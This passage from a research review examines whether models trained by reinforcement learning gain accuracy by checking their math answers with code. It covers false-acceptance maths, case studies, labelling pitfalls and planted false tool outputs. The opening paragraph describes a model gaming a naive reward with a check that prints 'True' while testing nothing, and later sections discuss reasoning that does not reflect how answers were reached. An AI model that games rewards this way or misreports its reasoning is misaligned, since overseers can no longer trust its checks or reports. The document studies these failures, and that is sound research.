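None of these experiments rewards a model for writing and running an accurate check of its own mathematical answer. The simplest such reward would give credit whenever the check printed "True", but a model could exploit it by learning to write a program that prints "True" and tests nothing. A safer reward would run each check on the known answer and on wrong answers from other rollouts, and give credit only if the check accepted the known answer and rejected the wrong ones. A program that simply contained the right answer would still pass, but the system could catch it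 by also trying it on a variant of the problem with different numbers.

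## Why a check by code can be cheap, and when it fails

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a check is worth its tokens and interpreter call only if it makes that answer right more often. This depends on how much work the check takes and which mistakes it can catch.

### Testing takes less work than finding

In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the player combines three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 99, 11, 46 and 48 and the target is 44, there are 24 orders for the numbers, 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 ways to choose the operations, so there are up to 24 × 5 × 64 = 7,680 expressions to try. Testing a proposed answer such as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) takes one evaluation, which gives 88 / 2 = 44.

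This advantage disappears when the problem is to find the largest of something or to count something, as in the AIME problem described earlier. The check then has to repeat a search, but it can still be easy because a computer does the searching.

### A loop takes few tokens

A model needs only a few dozen tokens to write a loop that tests ten million numbers, but to test them in prose it would have to write something about each one. Lin and Xu turned this contrast into a formal argument about token budgets. They call a strategy *feasible* for a model under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of writing a response that carries out the strategy within that budget. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text and code, and the interpreter's output.

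They then prove that an interpreter makes more strategies feasible. A model with an interpreter can always leave it unused, so it loses no strategies. The other half of the proof considers an algorithm whose number of steps grows with the problem size n. Each step takes at least some fixed number of tokens to write out in prose, so for a large enough n the prose exceeds the token limit, while the program stays about the same length. At ten tokens per number, for instance, a response of 16,384 tokens (the limit in their experiments) can test about 1,600 numbers in prose.

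As worded, the theorem states that a single problem size works for every budget. The proof shows only that each budget has such a size, and with a larger budget, prose could handle that size too. The theorem also compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but a model that reasons in prose may use a shorter algorithm, such as the formula n² for the sum of the first n odd numbers. The budget counts tokens but not running time. A loop over 10¹⁵ numbers is as short to write as a smaller loop, but at ten million numbers a second it would run for about three years.

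Their experiments are consistent with the argument but don't isolate the effect of the interpreter. Given 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems, their trained model with an interpreter solved about 79 that Qwen3-8B never solved in prose, and failed on about 9 that Qwen3-8B did solve. But the trained model had also gone through reinforcement learning, which could account for some of the difference.

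### The interpreter does not slip

An interpreter also carries out arithmetic exactly as the program specifies. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had small Llama models verify calculations that involved more and more three-digit numbers. As the calculations grew, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model fell sharply, while that of the 3-billion-parameter model stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code prevented most of this drop.

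Kang and colleagues explain the result by how much a verifier has to memorize. Consider a verifier that checks whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such statements, or two billion for numbers below 1,000. They argue that without a tool, a nearly perfect verifier has to store information about its training examples in proportion to M³, and that with a tool it needs to store none. One objection to the first claim is that a model that had learned to add column by column could check any sum without storing a table. For the second claim, they assume that the model always calls the tool correctly, which is much of what a small model has to learn.

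Lin and Xu also describe an extreme case, in which the solution requires the output of an idealised random function. A model without access to the function can only guess, and it guesses a 20-bit output correctly about once in a million attempts. Competition arithmetic is much easier, so for most checks the model could get the result without the interpreter, but using it is shorter and more reliable.

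A check by code can reject a correct answer even when the program runs exactly as written. Python stores most decimals approximately, so a program that squares its value for √2 and tests whether the result equals 2 prints "False".

### When a check raises accuracy

Five probabilities determine whether checking helps:

- p: the first answer is right
- a: a right answer passes the check
- f: a wrong answer passes the check (the false acceptance rate)
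- q: the model finds the right answer after the check rejects a wrong one
- s: the model still ends with the right answer after the check rejects a right one

Checking gains an answer when the first answer is wrong, the check rejects it and the model repairs it. The chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − f)q. Checking loses an answer when the first answer is right, the check rejects it and the model abandons it, which has a chance of p(1 − a)(1 − s). The change in accuracy is therefore

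gain = (1 − p)(1 − f)q − p(1 − a)(1 − s)

Some invented values illustrate how much depends on false acceptance. Suppose that p = 0.6, a = 0.98 and q = s = 0.5. Out of 1,000 problems, the model first gets 600 right and 400 wrong:

| | f = 0.2 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the check rejects | 320 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that the model repairs | 160 | 20 |
| Right answers lost to false alarms | 6 | 6 |
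| Correct answers at the end | 754 | 614 |
| Gain | 15.4 points | 1.4 points |

A check can also lower accuracy. If the model starts at 95% accuracy and the other values stay the same, the check raises accuracy by about 1 point when f is 0.2 but lowers it by 0.7 points when f is 0.9. At 95%, the check has few mistakes to catch and many right answers it could disturb. If the model cannot repair a wrong answer (q is zero), even a flawless check doesn't raise accuracy.

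Zou and colleagues' system, which checked solutions claim by claim, provides values for the two terms. Of its 680 answers, about 393 were wrong at first, and it corrected 152 of them, so (1 − f)q was about 0.39. It changed 5 of the 287 right answers to wrong ones, so (1 − a)(1 − s) was about 0.02. The difference, 147 answers, is the reported gain of 21.6 percentage points.

The formula is a more detailed version of one that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived for models that reconsider their answers without tools:

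new accuracy = old accuracy × CL + (1 − old accuracy) × CS

CL is the chance that a right answer stays right, here a + (1 − a)s. CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, here (1 − f)q. They treat both as constant from round to round, so accuracy approaches CS / (1 − CL + CS) however low it starts. They report that the resulting accuracy curve fits the results of five rounds of self-correction well.

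With the invented values, the limit would be 97.6% when f is 0.2 and 83.3% when f is 0.9. Repeated checks by code would probably fall short of this limit, because a program that accepts a wrong answer once will accept it every time. When f is 0.9, 360 of the 400 wrong answers pass the first check. If the model only reruns the same test, it never corrects them, and accuracy cannot exceed 64%. Further rounds help more if the model writes a different kind of check.

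### What the outcome reward reinforces

When the reward is 1 or 0, a check raises the average reward by exactly its gain. An outcome reward therefore favours checks with a positive gain, even though it doesn't score the checks themselves. Suppose half the rollouts on a problem include a check with f = 0.2. Those rollouts succeed 75.4% of the time, and the others 60%. GRPO then gives tokens in the checking rollouts an average advantage of about +0.16 and tokens in the others about −0.16.

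When f is 0.9, the averages are only +0.014 and −0.014. Even in a training step with 512 checking rollouts, chance typically moves their average advantage by about 0.04, which hides a difference this small. The difference would emerge only over many steps, and other influences on the model's habits could easily outweigh it in the meantime.

Limits and penalties reduce the gain further. When a model has only one call, as in the main *ToRL* experiments, using it to check an answer means it can't be used to compute one. A length limit matters when a check makes the response too long to finish. In the example with f at 0.9, the whole gain disappears if the extra text cuts off about 2.3% of responses that would otherwise have had the usual 61.4% chance of being right. With f at 0.2, the gain disappears if about 20% are cut off.

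A penalty of 0.05 for the extra length would likewise exceed a gain of 0.014 but not one of 0.154. As with *ToRL*'s penalty for crashed code, if every rollout on a problem is correct, the length penalty would make GRPO discourage the longer responses, including those with a valid check.

### The greatest four-digit number

A problem printed in *ReTool* shows how a wrong answer can pass every test in a natural check. The task is to find the greatest four-digit number N such that changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The answer is the sum of the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000.

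Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in prose, found N = 5624 and answered 5 + 624 = 629. Feng and colleagues present this as an example of how calculation in prose leads to numerical errors. But 5624 has the required property:

| Digit changed to 1 | Result | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1624 | 232 |
| Hundreds | 5124 | 732 |
| Tens | 5614 | 802 |
| Units | 5621 | 803 |

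A program that took 5624 and ran these four divisions would print "True" four times. The answer is still wrong, because the larger number 5694 also has the property. Its four changed versions are 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691, all multiples of 7, and the correct answer is 5 + 694 = 699.

The algebra explains the mistake. Write N as 1000A + 100B + 10C + D, and let r be its remainder on division by 7. Changing the thousands digit to 1 subtracts 1000(A − 1), and the result is a multiple of 7 only if 1000(A − 1) also has remainder r. The other digits give similar conditions. Since 1000, 100 and 10 leave remainders of 6, 2 and 3, all four of these expressions must have remainder r:

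6(A − 1), 2(B − 1), 3(C − 1), D − 1

Solving them together with the definition of N gives r = 3. The digits A, B, C and D must then leave remainders of 5, 6, 2 and 4. A, B and D can only be 5, 6 and 4, but C can be 2 or 9. The model had evidently chosen 2 and overlooked 9.

A program has to test other candidates to expose the error. After reinforcement learning, the model did this from the start, with a program that searched down from the largest four-digit numbers and stopped at 5694. That search covers 4,306 numbers. Checking them in prose would take about 43,000 tokens, at ten tokens each, but the program is only a few lines long. The complete check here takes hardly more tokens than the incomplete one.

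The search returns the right answer only if it tries candidates in the right order. If the loop over the tens digit had counted up instead of down, the program would have found 5624 first and returned it. Its result would then have matched the wrong answer reached in prose, so using the program as a second solution would not have exposed the error.

### Partial checks and shared errors

A check that tests only some of a problem's conditions is a *partial check*. The test of 5624 does not cover the condition "greatest", just as rStar2-Agent's check on 17 and 110 did not cover "least". In Countdown, a calculator confirms that (48 − 46) × (11 + 11) equals 44 but does not detect that the expression uses 11 twice and omits 99.

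A partial check can still be useful if something else covers the remaining conditions. Kang and colleagues use code only to remove solutions with wrong calculations. A reward model, which is trained to score solutions, then evaluates the reasoning in the rest. With this method of choosing among many generated solutions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on the MATH benchmark.

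A check that looks complete still fails when it repeats the solution's error. Suppose that 30 of a model's 40 wrong answers come from misreading the question and 10 from arithmetic errors. If the program repeats every misreading and catches every arithmetic error, f is 30/40 = 0.75. With the earlier values for the other probabilities, the gain is 4.4 points. As the model's arithmetic improves, misreadings cause a larger share of its wrong answers, so f rises and the check becomes less useful.

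A program that runs without an error is also weak evidence that its answer is right. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an interpreter and examined 960 responses to AIME problems. All the code ran successfully in 60.6% of the 345 correct responses and in 36.0% of the 615 wrong ones. Of the roughly 430 responses in which all the code ran, only about 209 (49%) were correct, compared with 36% of all responses.

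Bai and colleagues attribute the wrong responses in this group to faulty logic in the code, and they observed that the model tended to accept the output of such code without further checks. Some of these responses may instead contain correct code and a mistake in the surrounding prose. The model can stop looking for a mistake when the code returns a plausible number, whereas an error message prompts it to reconsider.

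Code helped least with geometry in their experiments. They suggest that geometry problems depend on setting up the right picture from the start, and a program built on the wrong picture calculates the wrong quantity, even if its arithmetic is exact. This could also explain why asking GPT-4 to verify its answers with code helped so little on geometry in 2023.

### Finite tests and proofs

A program can settle a claim about all four-digit numbers by trying each one, but it cannot try every whole number. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a check of the first 40 values would print "True" each time. At n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime.

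Sometimes a claim about infinitely many cases can be reduced to finitely many, for example by showing that only the remainder on division by 7 matters. Testing every remainder then completes the proof, but the proof also includes the argument for the reduction, which the program does not check.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied models that skip this step. They tested seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems, chosen so that Python would help but not be enough. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. But among solutions with correct answers, GPT-5, used as a judge, preferred those written without it by 52.4% to 47.6% on average. Arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

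They call this failure *tool-induced myopia*. Typically, the model tries many values and gives the lowest result as the answer without showing that no lower value exists. They read a small sample of solutions that their measures had marked as high risk and found the failure in 54.3%. In weaker models, phrases such as "let's verify programmatically" often came just before it.

The preference for solutions without code is modest, and it was reversed for two of the seven models. But the pattern fits the idea that programs remove calculation errors and leave gaps in the argument. An outcome reward gives full credit to a solution with such a gap if its final answer is right. When the team told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically, the judge preferred its reasoning, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

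A proof task has no final number for a program to test. Python can still find a counterexample to a false claim or check individual calculations. It can also help a model find a claim to prove. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically on others and then turned to an algebraic proof. Checking the proof itself would require a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of an argument written in a formal language.

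### Tokens and time

Published token counts don't separate checking from other uses of code. In *ReTool*, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to about 6,000 during reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues think the model replaced long calculations with short programs. Responses shortened early in training, then lengthened a little, perhaps because the model began to use code in more varied ways.

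These figures do not show how many tokens a check adds or saves. A check lengthens a response unless it replaces a longer one in prose, so if programs that compute answers shorten responses, they could hide the tokens added by programs that test answers. The model was also able to run code both before and after this stage of training, so the figures do not compare prose with code.

Bai and colleagues report a larger difference between models. Their model used an average of 1,726 tokens per response, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length in prose, used 13,831. The DeepSeek model was also right more often, 44.7% of the time compared with 34.4%. Long reasoning in prose includes a lot of rechecking, some of which may have contributed to the higher accuracy.

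Time is a separate cost, because the processors that run the model often sit idle while the sandbox executes a program. In *ToRL*, Li and colleagues measured the average length of a training step:

| Calls allowed per response | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 118 |
| 1 | 237 |
| 2 | 288 |

A hundred steps would take 3.3 hours without an interpreter, 6.6 hours with one call allowed and 8 hours with two. Allowing the first call doubles the time, and allowing the second adds 51 seconds per step. Those 51 seconds don't measure how long a check takes, because the second call need not be a check and many responses may not have used it.

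Using code can save tokens without making answers more accurate. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without tools on the same problems. Responses with code were shorter on average, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points on MATH and 0.6 points on the harder Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, GPT-5 barely changed, from 63.8% to 64.6%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 60.0%. The team concludes that running code helps only if the model has first turned the problem into a correct procedure. Most of these models had not been specially trained to use the interpreter they were given, so they may have used it less well than the models in *ToRL* or *ReTool*.

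### A calculator for Countdown

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, studied a case in which a check should take especially little effort. They trained a model on Countdown with a calculator that evaluates one expression per call. Calculation errors had been common in the model's earlier responses, and on problems with four numbers the model had also often failed to find a workable plan.

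They taught the model to check through worked examples. If a solution contained a wrong calculation, they corrected the value and inserted a calculator call at that point. If only the final answer was wrong, they added a call that exposed the error and then a continuation that reached the right answer. After answers that were already right, they added a call to confirm them. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based on the final answer. These are the shares of 1,024 new problems that the model solved in a single attempt:

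| Training | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Then 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

The calculator's 6-point advantage after reinforcement learning combines several effects. The calculator corrects intermediate steps as well as testing answers, and the examples written for it contained more correct solutions. Both runs had the same number of training steps, but the run with the calculator took 9.21 hours and the run without it took 5.73. Xu and Wang did not extend the shorter run to match, so it is unclear how much the extra time would have narrowed the gap.

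Xu and Wang print one puzzle, the one with 99, 11, 46 and 48, that the model solved in 4 of 16 attempts with the calculator and in none without it. In the successful response, the model found in prose that 88 / 2 = 44, went over the steps again and only then called the calculator, which returned 44. The model had therefore found the right expression and checked it in prose before the call, although Xu and Wang credit the call, which is a candidate test, with separating the right expression from the near misses.

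It isn't clear that a calculator would have helped in the failed response without one either. The model submitted (99 − 48) − 11 + 46, although it had already calculated that this equals 86 and written that 86 was too far from the target. It had detected the error but had no better answer, which corresponds to a low q in the formula.

During reinforcement learning with the calculator, the average number of calls per response rose from below one to about one. Xu and Wang conclude that the reward encouraged the model to use the tool where it helped. The rise could also have come from their examples, which had taught the model to follow a right answer with a confirming call. As the model found more right answers, it would have made more of these calls even if none changed the result.

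## How well the experiments show that the checks matter

The claim that reinforcement learning produces useful checks is true only if checks become more common during training and make answers correct more often. Most of the experiments described so far test only one of these conditions, if either.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the 2023 study of GPT-4 and seven experiments with reinforcement learning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reprints four of the prompts, which differ in ways that could affect checking. For example, *SimpleTIR*'s prompt describes the interpreter's result as auxiliary and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it".

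| Study | Starting model | Did the prompt invite code? | Worked examples first? | Code runs allowed | What the researchers measured | Checks separated from calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | GPT-4, no further training | Yes, and it asked for a check | No | No limit | Accuracy with and without the request; verdicts | Yes |
| *ToRL* | Qwen2.5-Math base | Yes | No | 1, or 2 in one comparison | Code ratio; share of code before the final answer | Only by position |
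| ZeroTIR | Qwen2.5 base | Probably | No | Up to 20 | Code use; runs per response | No |
| *SimpleTIR* | Qwen2.5 base | Optional | No | 1 to 5 turns | Reasoning patterns, labelled by a model | Yes, in correct responses only |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math base | Optional | No | 2, later 4 | Whether the code ran; accuracy | No |
| *ReTool* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Optional | Yes, with code | Several | Purpose of each program, labelled by a model | Yes, but without percentages |
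| *R1-Code-Interpreter* | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Yes | Yes, from GPT-4o | Small penalty beyond 6 turns | Share of responses with a check, labelled by a model | Yes |
| rStar2-Agent | Qwen3-14B-Base | It described the tool | Tool calls only | 10 turns, later 15 | Failed calls; uncertain tokens | No |

*R1-Code-Interpreter* provides the best evidence that checks become more common, but it did not measure whether they changed any answers. The best evidence that checks improve accuracy comes from the GPT-4 study, which involved no training.

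### What transcripts and scores can show

A printed response shows that a model can test an answer and correct it, as in *ToRL*'s twelve-ball problem. It doesn't show how often this happens, especially since researchers tend to print striking cases. The code ratio covers every response, but it counts all code, whether or not the code checks an answer.

Reports from the developers of large models have the same limitation. OpenAI's 2025 paper on competitive programming describes its o3 model comparing its solutions with brute-force ones, which try every possibility. Checking against a second solution suits programming well because a model can run a slow program and a fast one on many small inputs and look for disagreements, whereas a mathematics problem usually offers only one answer to compare. Like a transcript, the description shows that the model can check this way, but not how much its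 score depends on it.

Comparing a model's scores with and without Python does not separate the effect of checking answers with code from the effect of computing them with code. Checks could help even if the two scores are equal, because badly written programs elsewhere could cancel out the benefit. For example, GPT-5's scores in *TIDE-Bench* are almost equal, but this does not show whether its checks helped.

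### When a language model labels the checks

A model judge can sort the programs in thousands of responses by purpose, but it may misclassify a program because of how it is introduced. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) prints one of *ReTool*'s worked examples that shows the difficulty. A school has 152 students, and the task is to count those who take none of three subjects. The first program adds the class sizes, corrects for the overlaps and prints 3. A second program, introduced with "To verify", divides the students who take at least one subject into seven separate groups. These add up to 149, which again leaves 3.

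This check is a second solution by a different route, and it could have exposed a wrong sign in the first formula. Had the second program simply repeated that formula, the same introduction would have stood above a program that could expose almost nothing. A judge that relies on the wording would label both as verification. It could also miss a program that substitutes an answer into an equation without announcing a check. (The example also shows that *ReTool*'s cold start demonstrated checking by code at least once, so its model could have learned the habit there.)

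Such errors matter most when they change during training. Suppose a judge finds checks in 40% of responses before reinforcement learning and 55% after it. A human-labelled sample from before training shows that the judge recognises 90% of responses with a real check, but also flags 30% of those without one. The true share is then

(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 17%

If the error rates stay the same, the later share is (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 42%, so the share grew more than the judge's labels indicate. But training may teach the model to write "let me verify" above ordinary calculations. If the judge now flags 48% of the responses that contain no check, the later share is (0.55 − 0.48) / (0.90 − 0.48) ≈ 17%, and the share has not grown. Researchers therefore need human labels from both before and after training.

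Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, labelled everything by hand because they could not build an accurate model-based system for recognising how a model recovers from an error.

### Which habits predict success

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared three models on SymBench, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks, and used a fourth model to label behaviors in their responses. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of the tasks. The fourth model identified verification in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses and backtracking (abandoning a failed approach) in 44%. The other two models solved 36.2% and 10.3% of the tasks, with backtracking in 9% and 7% of their responses. Qwen3-8B also used the words "check" and "wait" more often.

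These labels do not measure code-based self-verification. The judge is told that the code cannot be run and that it should look for checks in the reasoning, such as confirming that a loop ends or estimating how long a program takes. The judge also applies the backtracking label broadly. In one printed response, a model wrote a program that tries every order of six books until one meets the conditions. The judge counted this as backtracking, although only the program discarded failed attempts and the model never changed its own approach.

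Comparing three models also leaves open whether the habits caused the success, since the models differ in much else. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore tried adding the habits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite *ReTool*'s worked examples to include verification, backtracking, subgoals and reasoning backwards from the goal, and kept the 1,915 of 2,000 rewrites with correct answers. They then trained models on either the original or the rewritten examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

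| Model | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The rewriting helped two models and hurt the strongest one. It changed four habits and the prose at once, so neither result can be attributed to verification.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a model's stop signal with "check", "let" or "wait" when it was about to stop reasoning, and did this twice per response. With "check", Qwen3-8B scored 28.8% on the mathematics tasks, compared with 28.9% when its stop signal was left in place. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score rose from 18.6% to 23.9% with "check", 23.3% with "wait" and 24.6% with "let". That model seems to have benefited from reasoning for longer, whether or not the added word was "check".

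### Idle checks in prose

Chen and colleagues, who trained models only to judge answers, write that most of what looks like checking in prose is fake and has little effect on the final answer. They cite two studies for this instead of measuring it themselves.

The first, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measures how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its answer. The researchers change the numbers in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3, make the model answer immediately, and record how its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier sentences intact and once with the numbers in those altered too. The sentence's score is the average size of the two changes:

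score = ½ × (|change, earlier sentences intact| + |change, earlier sentences altered|)

For example, altering a sentence might lower the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier reasoning is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it is not. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a sentence *decorative* if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the sentences written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters.

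Some of the decorative sentences were checks, but most were intermediate calculations. A low score can also mean that the model rightly ignored a faulty check of a correct answer. In one example, the model had correctly simplified an expression to cot x and then checked it. When the researchers put wrong numbers into the check, the model's confidence hardly changed.

Ignoring a check is a real failure when the check is correct and the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found cases of this. They recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it made more use of the check. In the recovered cases, the check contained information that the model could have used.

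In the second study, Yee and colleagues planted wrong numbers in correct solutions to school-level word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 continue from there. All three models recovered more often when the researchers had added 101 to a number than when they had added 1. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning it. These silent recoveries show that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. But the study measures recovery from errors and doesn't report how often checks are idle, so neither citation gives much support for the word "most".

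Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *T1*, provide better support in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark each possible answer in a response. In a sample of 100 responses, human readers accepted 94% of the 426 marked answers. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a *reflection*. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

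These percentages are for single reflections, and a response can contain several. Responses in the sample averaged 4.26 marked answers, or about 3.3 reflections after the first answer. If 2% of reflections correct an answer, there would be about 6.5 corrections per 100 responses, though later reflections may undo some of them. The measured benefit was smaller, as the text after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

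A high confirmation rate does not by itself show that the checks are poor. If a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, a perfect check will confirm 90% of them. The small gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the checks are poor, because it depends on whether the model corrected its wrong answers.

Kang and colleagues also cut off the reflections by stopping responses once they had produced a plausible answer, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%. They also trained models on solutions cut off at either the first or the sixth possible answer, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Checking and accuracy can therefore increase together in training even if the checks correct almost nothing, which is a reason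 for caution about similar correlations in the experiments with code.

### Does this carry over to executed code?

When a model checks its answer in prose, it writes both the test and the result, so an error in its reasoning can affect both. If it writes code instead, an interpreter computes the result independently, and that result can contradict the model's answer. But the check improves the answer only if the model acts on the result.

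Xu and colleagues studied models trained by reinforcement learning, including those from *ToRL*, *ReTool* and *SimpleTIR*. They used a model as a judge to check more than 32,000 responses for conflicts between the reasoning and the code's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong responses contained a conflict, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning instead of the output.

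In one example, the task was to find the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model reasoned that it was 18, its program returned 17, and it answered 18. The program was right. With u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis. For four models on four sets of problems, at least 15% of wrong answers followed a correct output like this. That share includes programs that computed an answer as well as programs that checked one.

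Xu and colleagues then tried to make the models use outputs better, without further training. When a model finished a block of code, their system calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of its tokens. If the confidence was at least 0.96, the system inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserted one suggesting that the model improve the code or reconsider its reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. *ToRL*'s 7B model went from 54.8% to 60.0%, and *ReTool*'s 32B model from 61.7% to 69.2%.

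After training with an outcome reward, these models were evidently still some way from making the best use of their code. If a model ignores the result of a check, running the check in code helps no more than writing it in prose, however reliable the interpreter is.

### Planting false outputs

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a tool's output by secretly replacing that output with a false one. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early example, gave models a broken calculator and found that they tended to copy its wrong answers.

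Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems. In one condition, they multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. The models gave the false value as their answer 35.5% of the time on average. The average was still 33.5% on problems the models could usually solve without code, and individual models ranged from 4.7% (Muse Glimmer-30B) to 60.2% (GPT-5.4-nano). On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, the average was about 21%.

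An interpreter's output can therefore override an answer that the model could have found alone. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, models often preferred their own reasoning, but two differences may explain the apparent conflict. The audit's figures on that preference come from wrong responses, which over-represent cases where the model trusted the wrong source. In the arithmetic test, the models usually had no earlier answer when they ran the code, and a model that has already argued for an answer may be less likely to change it.

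Yang and colleagues also found that models often made more calls when the output was false. In some responses, the reasoning included doubts about the output and even the correct value, but the final answer still gave the user the false one. Models can evidently detect a conflict without resolving it well. Asking them to verify outputs reduced the errors.

A smaller experiment, *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), compared models with and without requests or tools for checking their work. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 problems with calculation and algebra tools, and falsified at most one tool result per attempt. In one condition, the model was not asked to check its work. In another, the system intercepted the first answer and told the model to check its reasoning and tool use before answering again. In two more, the model had the option of calling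 a verifier.

| Condition, with one false result | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No request to check | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Compulsory check | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

The researchers read the transcripts and identified checks by hand, including those made without the verifier. In the two optional conditions, the models got 76 of 78 answers right when they checked and 12 of 31 when they did not. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, since a model is more likely to check when a result looks odd. The compulsory condition avoids much of that problem because the system prompted the model to check every time.

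Even so, some of the recoveries may have had little to do with checking. In 11 of the 55 attempts with a compulsory check, the model repeated the same call and received the true result, because only the first result was false. The problems were also easy enough to solve mentally. With tools that returned only true results, both models got every graded answer right without being asked to check, so there were no ordinary mistakes to find. The experiment shows that a requested check can catch a planted error in a calculation, but it doesn't show whether checks that arise in training catch a model's own errors.

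### Testing the check directly

A direct test would start with responses in which the model has stated an answer and is about to run a program to test it. From that point, researchers could continue each response in several ways and compare the final accuracy. With the invented values used earlier for a check with a false acceptance rate of 0.2, the results for 1,000 responses would be:

| What happens after the first answer | Right answers at the end |
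|---|---|
| The model has to give its answer at once | 600 |
| The program runs and returns its true output | 754 |
| The output always reports that the answer passed | 600 |
| The output always reports that the answer failed | 500 |

The difference between the first two rows is the benefit of the check. The last two rows show that the model responds to the result, because a false "passed" removes the benefit and a false "failed" makes the model abandon correct answers. If the model ignored the output, every row would be 600. If the check were a second solution to the problem, researchers would change the program's number instead of changing "passed" to "failed".

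Researchers can separate the effect of running code from that of rechecking in prose by blocking further calls while letting the model continue in prose. If the model then reached 620 right answers, rechecking in prose would account for 20 of the 154 extra answers, and running the code for the other 134. However, a model that has never had a call refused may become confused, so researchers should also refuse some calls that are not checks and measure how much accuracy falls.

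Running the same tests on the model before reinforcement learning would show whether training made its checks more useful as well as more common. During training, DART already produces branches with and without code from the same point in a response. Researchers could make part of this comparison by selecting the branches that start after a stated answer.
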